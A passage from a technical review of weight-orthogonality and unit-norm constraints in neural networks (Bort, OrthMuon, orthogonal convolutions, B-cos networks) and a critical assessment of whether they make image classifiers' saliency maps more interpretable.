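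Zhang and colleagues checked the effect on the digit network by plotting the entries of WᵀW. Bort moved the diagonal entries closer to 1 and the others closer to 0, while stochastic gradient descent with weight decay moved all of them towards 0. This confirms that Bort moves WᵀW towards I, but WᵀW could not reach I because all five of the network's weight matrices are wide. Even with orthonormal rows, the diagonal entries of WᵀW would average only m/n, which is between 0.32 and 0.75 in these layers.

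### Why a column penalty can produce orthonormal rows

Massart's identity, that the row and column penalties differ only by a constant, has a two-line proof. Let tr stand for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and recall that tr(AB) = tr(BA). Then

‖WᵀW − I‖² = tr(WᵀWWᵀW) − 2 tr(WᵀW) + n

= tr(WWᵀWWᵀ) − 2 tr(WWᵀ) + n = ‖WWᵀ − I‖² + n − m.

The row and column forms of the penalty are also equivalent in Bort's update, since W(WᵀW − I) = (WWᵀ − I)W. The penalty can therefore make the rows of a wide matrix orthonormal without a transpose.

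The result depends on measuring the deviation by the sum of squared entries. Massart shows that other common measures have different minima on wide matrices. If the penalty is the spectral norm of WᵀW − I (its largest singular value), every W whose singular values lie between 0 and √2 is a minimum, so the rows need not be orthonormal and may even be zero. If the penalty is the square of the sum of absolute entries, and W has one more column than it has rows, the rows become orthonormal but one column becomes zero, so the layer ignores that input.

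The absolute-entry penalty switches off neurons instead when it is applied to the rows of a tall matrix. Massart trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 1,000, 1,200 and 100 neurons under this penalty, and after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) many activations in the first two layers were close to zero. This did not happen in a network with layers of 750, 750 and 100, which never widen. Someone inspecting the first network might take the near-zero activations as a sign of selective features, but the penalty alone could explain them.

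### Normalising the rows

The simplest hard method controls only the lengths of the rows. After each gradient step, it divides every row by its norm, so (0.9, 1.2), which has norm 1.5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). To impose an upper bound C instead, it rescales only the rows whose norm exceeds C. Leimkuhler and colleagues turn such bounds into equations by adding a slack variable ξ that makes up the difference. For a single weight w with limit r, the equation is w² + ξ² = r², which ensures |w| ≤ r because ξ² can't be negative.

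Another option, weight normalisation, stores an unrestricted vector v and uses v/‖v‖ as the weights. The gradient with respect to v is perpendicular to v, so a plain gradient step always lengthens v. A longer v changes direction less for a step of the same size. Both methods give rows of norm 1, but the weights take different paths during training.

### Building orthogonal weights from unrestricted ones

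Orthogonal weight normalisation extends this idea from lengths to angles. Huang and colleagues let the optimiser update an unrestricted matrix V. They subtract each row's mean from its entries to get V_c, and compute the weights as

W = (V_cV_cᵀ)^(−1/2) V_c.

Multiplying out WWᵀ gives I. The formula keeps the rotations in V_c and sets every singular value to 1, so singular values of 1.5 and 0.5 both become 1 immediately. The training gradient passes back through the formula to V. W is the closest matrix to V_c among those with orthonormal rows that are linear combinations of V_c's rows. This closeness turned out to matter, since a variant that omitted the last rotation failed to converge even though its rows were also orthonormal.

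Subtracting each row's mean makes every row of W sum to zero, so adding the same constant to all the inputs leaves the layer's dot products unchanged. It also confines the rows to n − 1 dimensions, so at most n − 1 of them can be exactly orthonormal.

When a layer has more rows than columns, Huang and colleagues split the rows into groups and make each group orthonormal separately. In their convolutional networks the groups have 64 rows, which also limits the computation needed for the matrix calculation. Even so, an iteration took 0.46 seconds on a small image network, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, and 3.12 seconds on a large residual network, compared with 1.1. Only training is slower, because W can be computed once afterward and saved.

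The Cayley transform builds an orthogonal matrix by a different formula. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one for which Aᵀ = −A, and computes

Q = (I + A)⁻¹(I − A).

The Cayley transform, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, produces an orthogonal matrix Q from any real skew-symmetric matrix A (one whose transpose is −A). For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), Q has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which have norm 1 and are perpendicular. Training can adjust A freely within this form, or use the transform at each step to rotate the current weights. Q is orthogonal only if the inverse is accurate, and some implementations approximate it with the first few terms of a series. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one five-term version produced singular values from 0.86 to 1.00, whereas those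 of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1.

### Stepping along the constraint set

The matrices with orthonormal rows form a curved surface, called the Stiefel manifold, in the space of all m × n matrices. Manifold methods move along this surface. If W is on it and a step changes W by Δ, then

(W + Δ)(W + Δ)ᵀ = I + WΔᵀ + ΔWᵀ + ΔΔᵀ.

In a tangent step, the two middle terms cancel, leaving an error of ΔΔᵀ. For a step of size 0.1, this error is about 0.01. A second operation, the retraction, then removes it.

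Leimkuhler and colleagues skip the tangent calculation. They take an ordinary gradient step from W to a new matrix X, then repeat a correction several times. For orthonormal columns, it is

X ← X − ½W(XᵀX − I).

This correction resembles Bort's penalty term with αλ = ½, except that it runs repeatedly between gradient steps until little error remains. If a gradient step moves a 1 × 1 matrix from 1 to 1.1, the first correction brings it to 0.995 and the second to 0.99999.

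Huang and colleagues had poor results with manifold methods when they trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on handwritten digits. They tried two methods with tangent steps and one based on the Cayley transform. Training became unstable or diverged at learning rates above about 0.05, and at small rates it was stable but slower than unconstrained training. They concluded that such methods probably do not work in deep feedforward networks without careful design or tuning. Hu and colleagues have since used a manifold method to train language models with up to 3.1 billion parameters, so the instability was not inherent in the approach.

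### OrthMuon

Hu and colleagues call their method OrthMuon because it builds on Muon, an optimiser that gives all the singular values of each update roughly the same size. OrthMuon stores a matrix Q with orthonormal rows and updates it in three stages:

1. Combine the current gradient with earlier ones, then apply five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, a series of matrix products that pushes singular values towards 1. The result is the direction Z.
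2. Remove the part of Z that would break the constraint and take the step A = Q − ηs(Z − sym(ZQᵀ)Q). Here η is the learning rate, s is a scale that depends on the matrix's shape, and sym(X) is the average of X and Xᵀ.
3. Compute the error E = AAᵀ − I and set Q to (I − E/2 + 3E²/8 − 5E³/16 + 35E⁴/128)A.

The nearest matrix to A with orthonormal rows is (I + E)^(−1/2)A, and the polynomial in stage 3 is the first terms of the Taylor series for that inverse square root. Computing the polynomial requires only matrix products, which graphics processors do quickly.

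For example, suppose the matrix has a single row, with Q = (1, 0), Z = (0.6, 0.8) and ηs = 0.125, a much larger step than in real training. Stage 2 removes the part of Z that points along Q, leaving (0, 0.8), and gives A = (1, −0.1). The squared length of A is 1.01, so E = 0.01, and stage 3 multiplies A by 0.995037. By Hu and colleagues' proven error bound, the squared length of the result differs from 1 by at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Rounding errors still build up over a long run, so OrthMuon makes an exact correction at 50 evenly spaced steps.

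Most of their experiments divide the matrix's rows into blocks of d and require orthonormality only within each block. With d = 1, the constraint only requires each row to have unit norm. With d = 32 in a matrix of 1,024 rows, it makes about 3 per cent of all pairs of rows orthogonal.

In their main comparison, each row also has a learned length, so the weights that act on the input are W = DQ, where D is a diagonal matrix of these lengths. The rows of W are still at right angles within each block but can have any length, so W loses the norm bound that Bort's argument depends on. Another version replaces D with a matrix that mixes the rows of a block, so the stored factor Q is orthogonal but W generally isn't.

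Enforcing the constraint adds little computation if the blocks are small. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, stages 2 and 3 add a calculated 0.9 per cent to the arithmetic of the Newton–Schulz iteration with d = 32, and 47 per cent if the block is the whole matrix. On eight GB300 processors, the 360-million-parameter model processed 2.107 million tokens (words or word pieces) per second in training with d = 32, 1.3 per cent fewer than the 2.134 million with ordinary Muon. At 1.3 billion parameters, there was no measurable slowdown with d = 32. Language-model losses were mostly better with d = 1.

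OrthMuon chooses a direction and then projects it, whereas Manifold Muon searches for the best tangent direction, which takes an inner loop at every step. In *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, Yoshihara (2026) used 20 rounds of this search per step on a language model with about 124 million parameters, and compared orthonormal columns with a weaker constraint that keeps columns at right angles but doesn't fix their lengths. Both runs with the weaker constraint on the attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, became unstable as the largest singular value grew very rapidly. The runs with orthonormal columns there stayed stable. Right angles alone clearly do not keep weights bounded, but the weaker constraint may still be workable, since Yoshihara used a single random seed and no weight decay on the constrained weights.

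### What holds when training stops

Apart from rounding errors, the methods guarantee the following:

| Method | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty, as in Bort | no exact property | orthogonality or any fixed norm bound |
| Row normalisation | every row has norm 1, or at most C | angles between rows |
| Orthogonal weight normalisation | orthonormal rows within each group | angles between rows in different groups |
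| Cayley transform with an accurate inverse | an orthogonal Q | orthogonality of other matrices that multiply Q |
| OrthMuon without learned lengths | orthonormal rows within each block | angles between rows in different blocks |
| OrthMuon with learned row lengths | rows at right angles within each block | row norms, angles between blocks |

Huang and colleagues object to penalties because a penalised network ends training outside the constraint set. When an interpretability method relies on the transpose, anyone with the finished weights can measure the remaining error by computing WᵀW or WWᵀ. Readers have to guess this error if a paper reports only λ.

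### Why orthonormal filters don't make a convolution orthogonal

In a convolutional layer, the constraints usually apply to the flattened kernel, the matrix that acts on one patch. Huang and colleagues orthogonalise that matrix. The whole layer applies the same filters at every position, so its matrix is much larger, with one row for each filter at each position.

Take a signal of four numbers that wraps around at the ends, and one filter, (0.6, 0.8), that moves one position at a time. The flattened kernel is a single row of norm 1, so its rows are orthonormal. The full matrix has the rows

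(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6).

Neighbouring rows overlap and have a dot product of 0.48. The signal (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes 1.4 times as long, while (1, −1, 1, −1) shrinks to a fifth of its length. If the filter moved two positions at a time, the patches would not overlap and the rows of the full matrix would be orthonormal.

*Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that an orthogonal kernel is necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution. It proposes a penalty based on the convolution's full matrix. Every row of this matrix is a shifted copy of a filter, so the dot products between rows depend only on the filters and the shift, and a program can check them without writing out the whole matrix. The paper reports little computational overhead.

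The full matrix can also have a different shape from the flattened kernel. Suppose a layer has C input channels, M output channels and k × k filters that move S positions at a time. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) proves exact conditions for images that wrap around at the edges and are large enough to hold the filter. If M ≥ CS², orthonormal columns are possible exactly when S ≤ k. If M ≤ CS², orthonormal rows are possible exactly when M ≤ Ck². By these conditions, three of the five convolutions in Bort's digit network could have orthonormal columns, although none of their flattened kernels can. The network pads its images instead of wrapping them, so the theorem is only a guide.

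However, penalising the flattened kernel does not produce those orthonormal columns. In the digit network's first layer, a pixel away from the edge affects the output through each of the 200 kernel weights once. The squares of those weights must add up to 1 for the full matrix to have orthonormal columns, but the penalty encourages each of the eight filters to have norm 1, which would make the squares add up to 8.

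## Did the constraints make image classifiers easier to explain?

In tests from 2022 and 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that Bort made it easier to reconstruct a network's inputs and usually improved its saliency maps. Easier reconstruction follows fairly directly from the constraint. The saliency gains are harder to interpret because most are small and the tests lack some important controls.

The explainability tests use two convolutional networks that Zhang and colleagues designed themselves, the five-layer digit network and the twelve-layer network for ImageNet. They trained the five-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a wider version of it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained these small networks with and without Bort's penalty, keeping the learning rate and weight decay the same, for 40 epochs in batches of 256 images. They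 also trained two vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, but report only their accuracy, so whether Bort makes transformers easier to explain is untested.

### Recovering each layer's input

Zhang and colleagues first checked that Bort moved WᵀW towards I. They then measured how well the transposed weights reconstructed the input to each layer of the digit network. The relative error was much lower with Bort than with ordinary training in every layer.

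Part of this difference may come from the size of the weights. The ordinary network had weight decay, which pushed all the entries of WᵀW towards zero, and small weights give a small reconstruction even when the layer loses no information. Suppose a square layer has the weights 0.3Q, where Q is orthogonal. Applying the transpose to the layer's output returns 0.09 times the input, a relative error of 0.91, but dividing the result by 0.09 recovers the input exactly. A fairer test would fit one scaling factor to each layer before measuring the error. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test, so their result doesn't show how much of the ordinary network's error comes from lost information rather than small weights.

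Bort's own error cannot fall to zero on every input, because the flattened matrices in both versions of the small network are all wide. With orthonormal rows and white inputs, the fraction m/n that a layer retains leaves a root-mean-square relative error of √(1 − m/n). Applying this formula to the published layer sizes gives the following values:

| Layer | Digit network: inputs → outputs | Error | CIFAR-10 network: inputs → outputs | Error |
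|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 → 8 | 0.82 | 75 → 24 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 32 → 24 | 0.50 | 96 → 64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 384 → 288 | 0.50 | 1,024 → 512 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1,152 → 864 | 0.50 | 2,048 → 1,536 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7,776 → 2,592 | 0.82 | 13,824 → 4,608 | 0.82 |

Real inputs are not white, so a layer may do better than this. The values also apply to single patches, not to a whole image rebuilt from overlapping patches. Still, they show how far these networks are from the exact recovery in the derivation. Storing W transposed in the code would not help, since the row and column penalties have the same gradient.

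Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker saliency maps on ImageNet to network width. They say in their conclusion that the derivation assumes a sufficiently wide network, and they leave narrow and very deep networks to future work.

### Pictures from guided backpropagation

Zhang and colleagues ran guided backpropagation from the fifth layer of the small networks and the eighth layer of the large one to see what a high layer retains of an image. They report that the pictures from Bort networks preserved edges and textures, while those from ordinary networks were cluttered. They picked the appendix images at random, so these are less likely to be only the flattering examples.

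The constraint plausibly explains this. When a signal passes forward through a layer and back through its transpose, its component along each singular direction is multiplied by the square of that direction's singular value. If a layer has singular values of 1 and 0.5, the weaker component returns at a quarter of its original strength. After five such layers with their weaker directions aligned, it returns at about a thousandth. Bort pushes singular values towards 1, so fewer details should fade.

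However, a clear picture from guided backpropagation may have little to do with how the network classifies the image. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) concluded from a mathematical analysis, supported by experiments, that the method essentially recovers part of the image, unrelated to the network's decisions. Its pictures are easier to read than plain gradient maps, but they depend less on the class the map is supposed to explain.

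*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a direct test for this kind of problem, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. One version starts at the output and randomises more layers at each step, while another randomises only one layer. In a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes when the weights change. An explanation that stays the same when the weights change cannot be describing what the model learned.

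Guided backpropagation did badly on this test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reviews the results and reports that the method gave similar maps even after every layer had random weights, whereas plain gradient maps changed a great deal as the randomisation progressed. It describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector.

However, the later paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. In some of its experiments, each image contained a shape and a digit, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. On tasks like this, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.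 Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned, at least when the image contains something irrelevant to the label. An MNIST image contains a single digit on a blank background, so a method that only traces edges will also highlight the digit.

The comparison between Bort and ordinary training is still a fair test of reconstruction despite these findings. Both networks went through the same backward procedure, so the procedure alone can't explain why one set of pictures was clearer. But the findings undermine the pictures as evidence of what the network learned. Bort's derivation deliberately leaves out the data, so any matrix with orthonormal columns, even a random one, reconstructs the input to its layer. A network with random orthogonal weights might therefore produce pictures as clear as those from a trained Bort network. Testing such a network would be the natural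 control, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

### Salient Activation Tracking

Zhang and colleagues also designed a saliency method, Salient Activation Tracking (SAT), to exploit the constraint. It starts from the activations of a high layer, which form a stack of small grids called channels, one for each filter. SAT then works as follows:

1. Find the largest activation in each channel.
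2. Select the 64 channels where this value is highest.
3. For each selected channel, make a copy of the stack in which every activation is zero except the one at the channel's peak, which gets a fixed value.
4. Trace that single activation back to the pixels by backpropagation.
5. Turn the resulting picture into a mask by setting pixels above a threshold to 1 and all others to 0.
6. Multiply each mask by its channel's largest activation and add up the results.

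For example, suppose SAT selects two channels, with peaks of 3 and 1, and the image has four pixels. If the masks are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the saliency map is 3 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1, 0) = (3, 4, 1, 0), so the second pixel counts as the most important.

SAT relies on both parts of Bort's argument. The norm bound is supposed to help with step 6, which treats a large activation as a sign of importance. Orthogonality is supposed to help with step 4, which depends on backpropagation leading to the right pixels.

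None of the six steps in SAT refers to a class, so SAT gives the same map whether someone asks why the network chose "cat" or why it rejected "dog". Class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, weights each channel by its contribution to the chosen class. In the small networks, SAT starts from the last layer before the classifier, so it leaves out only the final weights. In the ImageNet network, it starts from the eighth of twelve layers, so it also leaves out what the last four layers do.

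Any advantage for SAT over CAM in the small networks could also come partly from their pooling, which is unrelated to orthogonality. After the fifth layer, these networks pass only the largest activation in each channel to the classifier, and SAT traces exactly those activations. CAM uses the whole grid, including activations that never reach the classifier.

A randomisation test would show how far SAT's maps depend on what the network learned, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports such a test for HiT, an image network designed to be interpretable. It randomised HiT layer by layer and compared the resulting saliency maps with the originals. The paper interprets the low correlations as evidence that the original maps reflected the trained model. A low correlation for SAT would answer the main concern about its use of backpropagation.

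### Deletion and insertion scores

For a numerical comparison, Zhang and colleagues used deletion and insertion scores. The deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and tracks the network's score for the class. If the map ranks the most important pixels highest, the score drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

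Six saliency methods were scored on three datasets. The table gives the results for three of the methods: CAM, SAT and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of images running from a blank one to the real one. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second is for Bort.

| Method | Dataset | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
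|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | MNIST | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
| CAM | CIFAR-10 | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| CAM | ImageNet | 0.49 → 0.44 | 0.67 → 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | MNIST | −0.04 → −0.07 | 0.73 → 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10 | −0.37 → −0.44 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | ImageNet | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.79 → 0.88 |
| SAT | MNIST | 0.26 → 0.05 | 0.61 → 0.80 |
| SAT | CIFAR-10 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
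| SAT | ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.78 → 0.84 |

Across all six methods, Bort improved 17 of the 18 insertion scores. The exception was CAM on MNIST, which got worse on both insertion and deletion. Of the 18 deletion scores, 12 improved, three got worse and three didn't change.

SAT's result on MNIST is by far the largest improvement, but it is weak evidence about the constraint alone. Zhang and colleagues developed SAT because they thought existing methods failed to take full advantage of Bort, which they gave as the reason some scores had not improved. A method built for constrained networks should do better on them, and on the ordinary MNIST network SAT had the worst scores of all six methods on both tests. The five existing methods are better evidence of what Bort does by itself. On MNIST, their deletion scores did not change on average, and their insertion scores rose by 0.04. On ImageNet,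 deletion fell by about 0.03 and insertion rose by about 0.07.

The choice of saliency method often mattered more than the constraint. On the ordinary ImageNet network, switching from CAM to integrated gradients lowered the deletion score from 0.49 to 0.07, while keeping CAM and training with Bort lowered it only to 0.44. Even on networks trained with Bort, integrated gradients beat SAT in both tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

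The scores for integrated gradients also avoid the main objection to guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested with unmodified gradients responded to randomised weights. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, another image classifier, randomising the last layer alone brought the rank correlation with the original map close to zero. Bort's gain with this method on ImageNet, from 0.79 to 0.88 on insertion, is therefore better evidence than the reconstructed pictures.

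Insertion and deletion scores depend on the network as well as the map. Suppose two networks have equally good maps, but one gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the full image and the other gives it 0.9. If the curves are straight lines between zero and these values, the areas are 0.35 and 0.45, so the more confident network does better on insertion and worse on deletion. Bort raised accuracy in most of the classification tests, so it plausibly raised confidence too. Higher confidence could explain some of the insertion gains, but it would make deletion scores worse. Bort improved both scores in 12 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset, which is reasonable evidence that the maps themselves improved. Scoring each network with pixels in random order would make the case stronger, because it would show how well each network classifies incomplete images regardless of the map.

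Zhang and colleagues do not explain the negative deletion scores. The area under a curve of probabilities can't be negative, so the curves must plot something else. They may plot the network's raw class scores, which can be negative, or probabilities rescaled so that the blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 1. With rescaling, a negative value would mean that partly deleted images scored below the blank one. Rescaling seems more likely, because the insertion scores all lie between 0.61 and 0.88 and raw scores have no natural upper limit. If so, the example of the two confident networks matters less, because both curves would end at 1. But it would also be unclear whether the change from −0.37 to −0.44 on CIFAR-10 is an improvement, since it could mean only that partly deleted images mislead the Bort network even more than they mislead the ordinary one.

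Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars for these scores. Scores would differ somewhat even between two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights, and without repeated runs, readers can't tell whether changes of 0.01 to 0.05 exceed that variation. The 36 comparisons are also not independent, because the six methods explain the same networks on each dataset. If one Bort network happened to suit saliency maps well, the scores of several methods would probably improve together.

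### Images from 64 activations

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to rebuild the input image from a tiny fraction of the digit network's fifth-layer activations. That layer has 2,592 channels, each a 6 × 6 grid, for a total of 93,312 activations. They selected the 64 channels with the highest peaks, set each peak to 1 and set all other activations in the layer to zero. Guided backpropagation from these 64 values produced a recognisable digit for the Bort network but not for the ordinary one.

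This is less compression than it appears. Each of the 64 values is 1, so only their channels and grid positions carry information. Specifying those takes about 760 bits, nearly as many as the 784 bits needed to store a 784-pixel MNIST image in pure black and white.

The backward pass also uses more than those 64 values, because guided backpropagation relies on a stored record of which neurons were active. In the digit network, going by the published layer sizes, the ReLUs below the fifth layer contribute 46,880 on-or-off entries to this record. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 64 activations are enough to represent a digit. The record alone isn't enough to reconstruct one, because the ordinary network also had a record and its reconstructions failed.

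Zhang and colleagues then traced each of the 64 activations back separately and grouped the pictures with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They say the groups are related to patterns in the digits, and conclude that the network is "compositional and understandable". But K-means always divides its data into the number of groups it is given, and they don't measure how well the groups match strokes or other parts of a digit. They also don't test whether people can predict from a group what its channels respond to.

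Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined two images to produce adversarial examples, images designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They took the 64 most active channels for a target image, such as a digit, and placed a value in each at the position where that channel peaked for a different source image. Tracing the result back to the pixels gave a picture that could resemble the source while the network classified it as the target. The method needs no further training, and they say the pictures easily fool the classifier.

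This result is less surprising given that the final pooling step discards the position of each channel's peak. If the combined activations went straight to the classifier, they would look much like those of the target. The experiment really tests whether the same channels become active again when the picture passes through the network from the first layer. If they do, that is evidence for invertibility. This test is stricter than judging a reconstruction by eye.

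But Zhang and colleagues do not give a success rate or test whether people still recognise the source image. They also do not say which image's record of active neurons they use in the backward pass. If they use the source image's record, some of the resemblance to the source may come from that record rather than from the 64 activations.

### Independent evidence

No other group is known to have repeated these experiments as of October 2026, although a small replication could easily go unnoticed. *Harnessing Orthogonality to Train Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2024) cites Bort, but it is about training networks whose weight matrices can be written as products of smaller ones, and it does not test Bort's interpretability claims.

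The smaller experiments should be easy to repeat, because Zhang and colleagues have published their code and ran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments on a single consumer graphics card. Several runs from different starting weights would give the error bars that the saliency scores lack. The same networks could also be used for the missing controls, such as random orthogonal weights and removing pixels in random order.

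## Do unit-norm weights make attributions clearer, or does something else?

Like Bort, also from 2022, *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) linked the length of weight vectors to clearer explanations. It gave every weight vector a norm of exactly 1 and multiplied each neuron's output by a power of the cosine between its weights and its input. The saliency maps of these networks score far better than those of ordinary networks on one common test. Later papers varied the norm and the cosine separately, and their results suggest that the cosine is the more likely cause of the improvement.

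### A neuron that discounts poor matches

A B-cos neuron scales its weights to norm 1, which gives the vector ŵ, and then computes

(ŵ · z) × |cos θ|^(B − 1).

Here θ is the angle between the weights ŵ and the input z, and B is a constant that the researcher chooses before training. Because ŵ has norm 1, the dot product ŵ · z equals ‖z‖ cos θ. The output therefore has size ‖z‖ |cos θ|^B and the same sign as cos θ. If B = 1, the formula describes a linear neuron with unit-norm weights and no bias.

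With B = 2 and an input of norm 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09, so the better match produces nine times the output. A linear neuron with unit-norm weights would give 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3.

If all the weight vectors in a layer have unit norm, that alone ranks the layer's neurons by the cosine between their weights and the input. Bort only sets an upper bound on the norm, so norms can still differ between neurons and change the ranking. Raising the exponent B in a B-cos network leaves the cosine ranking unchanged and widens the gaps between neurons.

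Böhle and colleagues argue that the two ingredients together push weights towards the inputs. As in Bort's argument, a neuron reaches its maximum output, here ‖z‖, only when its weights point along z. They train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises. Training therefore favours large outputs, and because the weights cannot grow longer, it can increase the outputs only by turning the weights towards the inputs. A higher B penalizes poor alignment more.

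The power B also affects whether a neuron specialises. Suppose a neuron receives two inputs of norm 1 at right angles to each other. Weights halfway between them have a cosine of 0.71 with each, while weights that match one input have cosines of 1 and 0. The total outputs are as follows:

| B | Weights halfway between | Weights along one input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1 |

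With unit norms alone, a neuron that maximised its total output would learn the blend. In this example, specialising gives a larger total output only when B exceeds 2. Real training also penalises large outputs for the wrong class, so this threshold may not apply there.

### One matrix for the whole network

Once the input is known, the cosines are just numbers. Multiplying each row of the unit-norm matrix by its own |cos θ|^(B − 1) gives a new matrix W̃(z), and the layer's output is W̃(z)z. The next layer does the same to its own input. For a stack of L layers without biases, the output is

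W̃_L ⋯ W̃₂W̃₁z = W(z)z,

where W(z) is the product of all the layers' matrices. This product is called the dynamic linear summary, because it changes with the input.

Here is a two-layer network with B = 2. The first layer has neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second has a single neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8), and the input is z = (0.6, 0.8). The cosines between the input and the first layer's weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so W̃₁ has rows (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the outputs are (0.36, 0.64). The second layer's neuron has a cosine of about 0.991 with these outputs, so W̃₂ is (0.595, 0.793). The product W̃₂W̃₁ is (0.357, 0.635). Multiplying its entries by those of z gives contributions of 0.214 and 0.508, which add up to the network's output of 0.722.

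For an image classifier, each row of W(z) corresponds to one class and has the shape of an image. Böhle and colleagues can display these rows in colour because they give the network six colour channels: the usual three (r, g, b) and their complements (1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b). This encoding also lets dark pixels contribute, since a black pixel would otherwise be a vector of zeros.

Biases would break the equation, because a constant that a layer adds to its output belongs to no input. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, found this problem in an image generator that takes several inputs, each of which acts as a bias for the others. When they rebuilt a generated picture from the summary alone, it was noticeably too dark. Rescaling the colour channels brought it close to the original, but the summary was no longer exact. The B-cos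 versions also generated worse images.

Contributions in an exact summary add up to the output for a given input, but they do not predict how the output changes when the input changes. Take one neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8), B = 2 and the input (0.6, 0.8). Its output is 1, with contributions of 0.36 and 0.64. Setting the second input to zero lowers the output to 0.216, not 0.36, because the cosine between the input and the weights also falls.

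An exact map is not necessarily readable. For each input, an ordinary ReLU network without biases can also be summarized exactly by a matrix, since each ReLU either passes its input on or multiplies it by zero. Böhle and colleagues note that people generally cannot make sense of these matrices. The case for B-cos networks therefore depends on the claim that W(z) resembles the relevant parts of the input, which requires evidence beyond the algebra.

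Expressing the summary in units larger than pixels can make it easier to use. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which find concepts in a layer's activations. Because everything above that layer is dynamic linear, the method can compute exactly how much each concept contributed to each class score. This does not guarantee that the concepts make sense to people.

### The first image classifiers

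Böhle and colleagues tested their maps with the grid pointing game. They arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, asked for a saliency map for one class at a time, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct image. A map that spread its attribution evenly would score 11 per cent. They built 500 grids from the images that the network had classified correctly and most confidently.

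On ImageNet, the built-in maps of all the B-cos networks came close to a perfect score and beat every other saliency method that Böhle and colleagues tried on the same networks. None of those methods explained the conventional networks as well either. The accuracies from 2022 were:

| Network | Conventional | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
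| InceptionNet | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet's accuracy to 74.4 per cent. Computing the cosines increased training and inference time by up to 60 per cent, though Böhle and colleagues expected better code to reduce this overhead.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gives more evidence about the cause. Böhle and colleagues trained a nine-layer network with values of B from 1 to 2.5, and all versions had unit-norm weights by definition. As B increased, localisation rose substantially and the maps went from noise to recognisable parts of the objects, so unit norms alone were not enough to produce clear maps in this network. Accuracy was 93.5 per cent at B = 1, peaked at 93.8 per cent at B = 1.25 and fell to 92.4 per cent at B = 2.5.

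The pointing game is easy in one respect, because a map only has to pick out the right image, not the right part of it. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compared maps with annotated regions inside X-rays, measuring overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. A B-cos network's exact maps scored 1.6 per cent, while FinerCAM, a relative of class activation mapping, scored 11.5 per cent on the same network. But the exact maps scored higher than FinerCAM, 13.2 against 10.6, on a measure of how much attribution fell inside the regions. One likely reason is that the exact maps consist of scattered fine detail, which can lie inside a region without filling it.

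### Taking away the unit norms

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted pre-trained networks to avoid training from scratch. A conventional layer is a B-cos layer with B = 1, added biases, and weights of any norm. They removed the biases, set B to 2 and trained for another 90 epochs. They left the weights unnormalised because scaling them to norm 1 would have changed what the pre-trained network computed.

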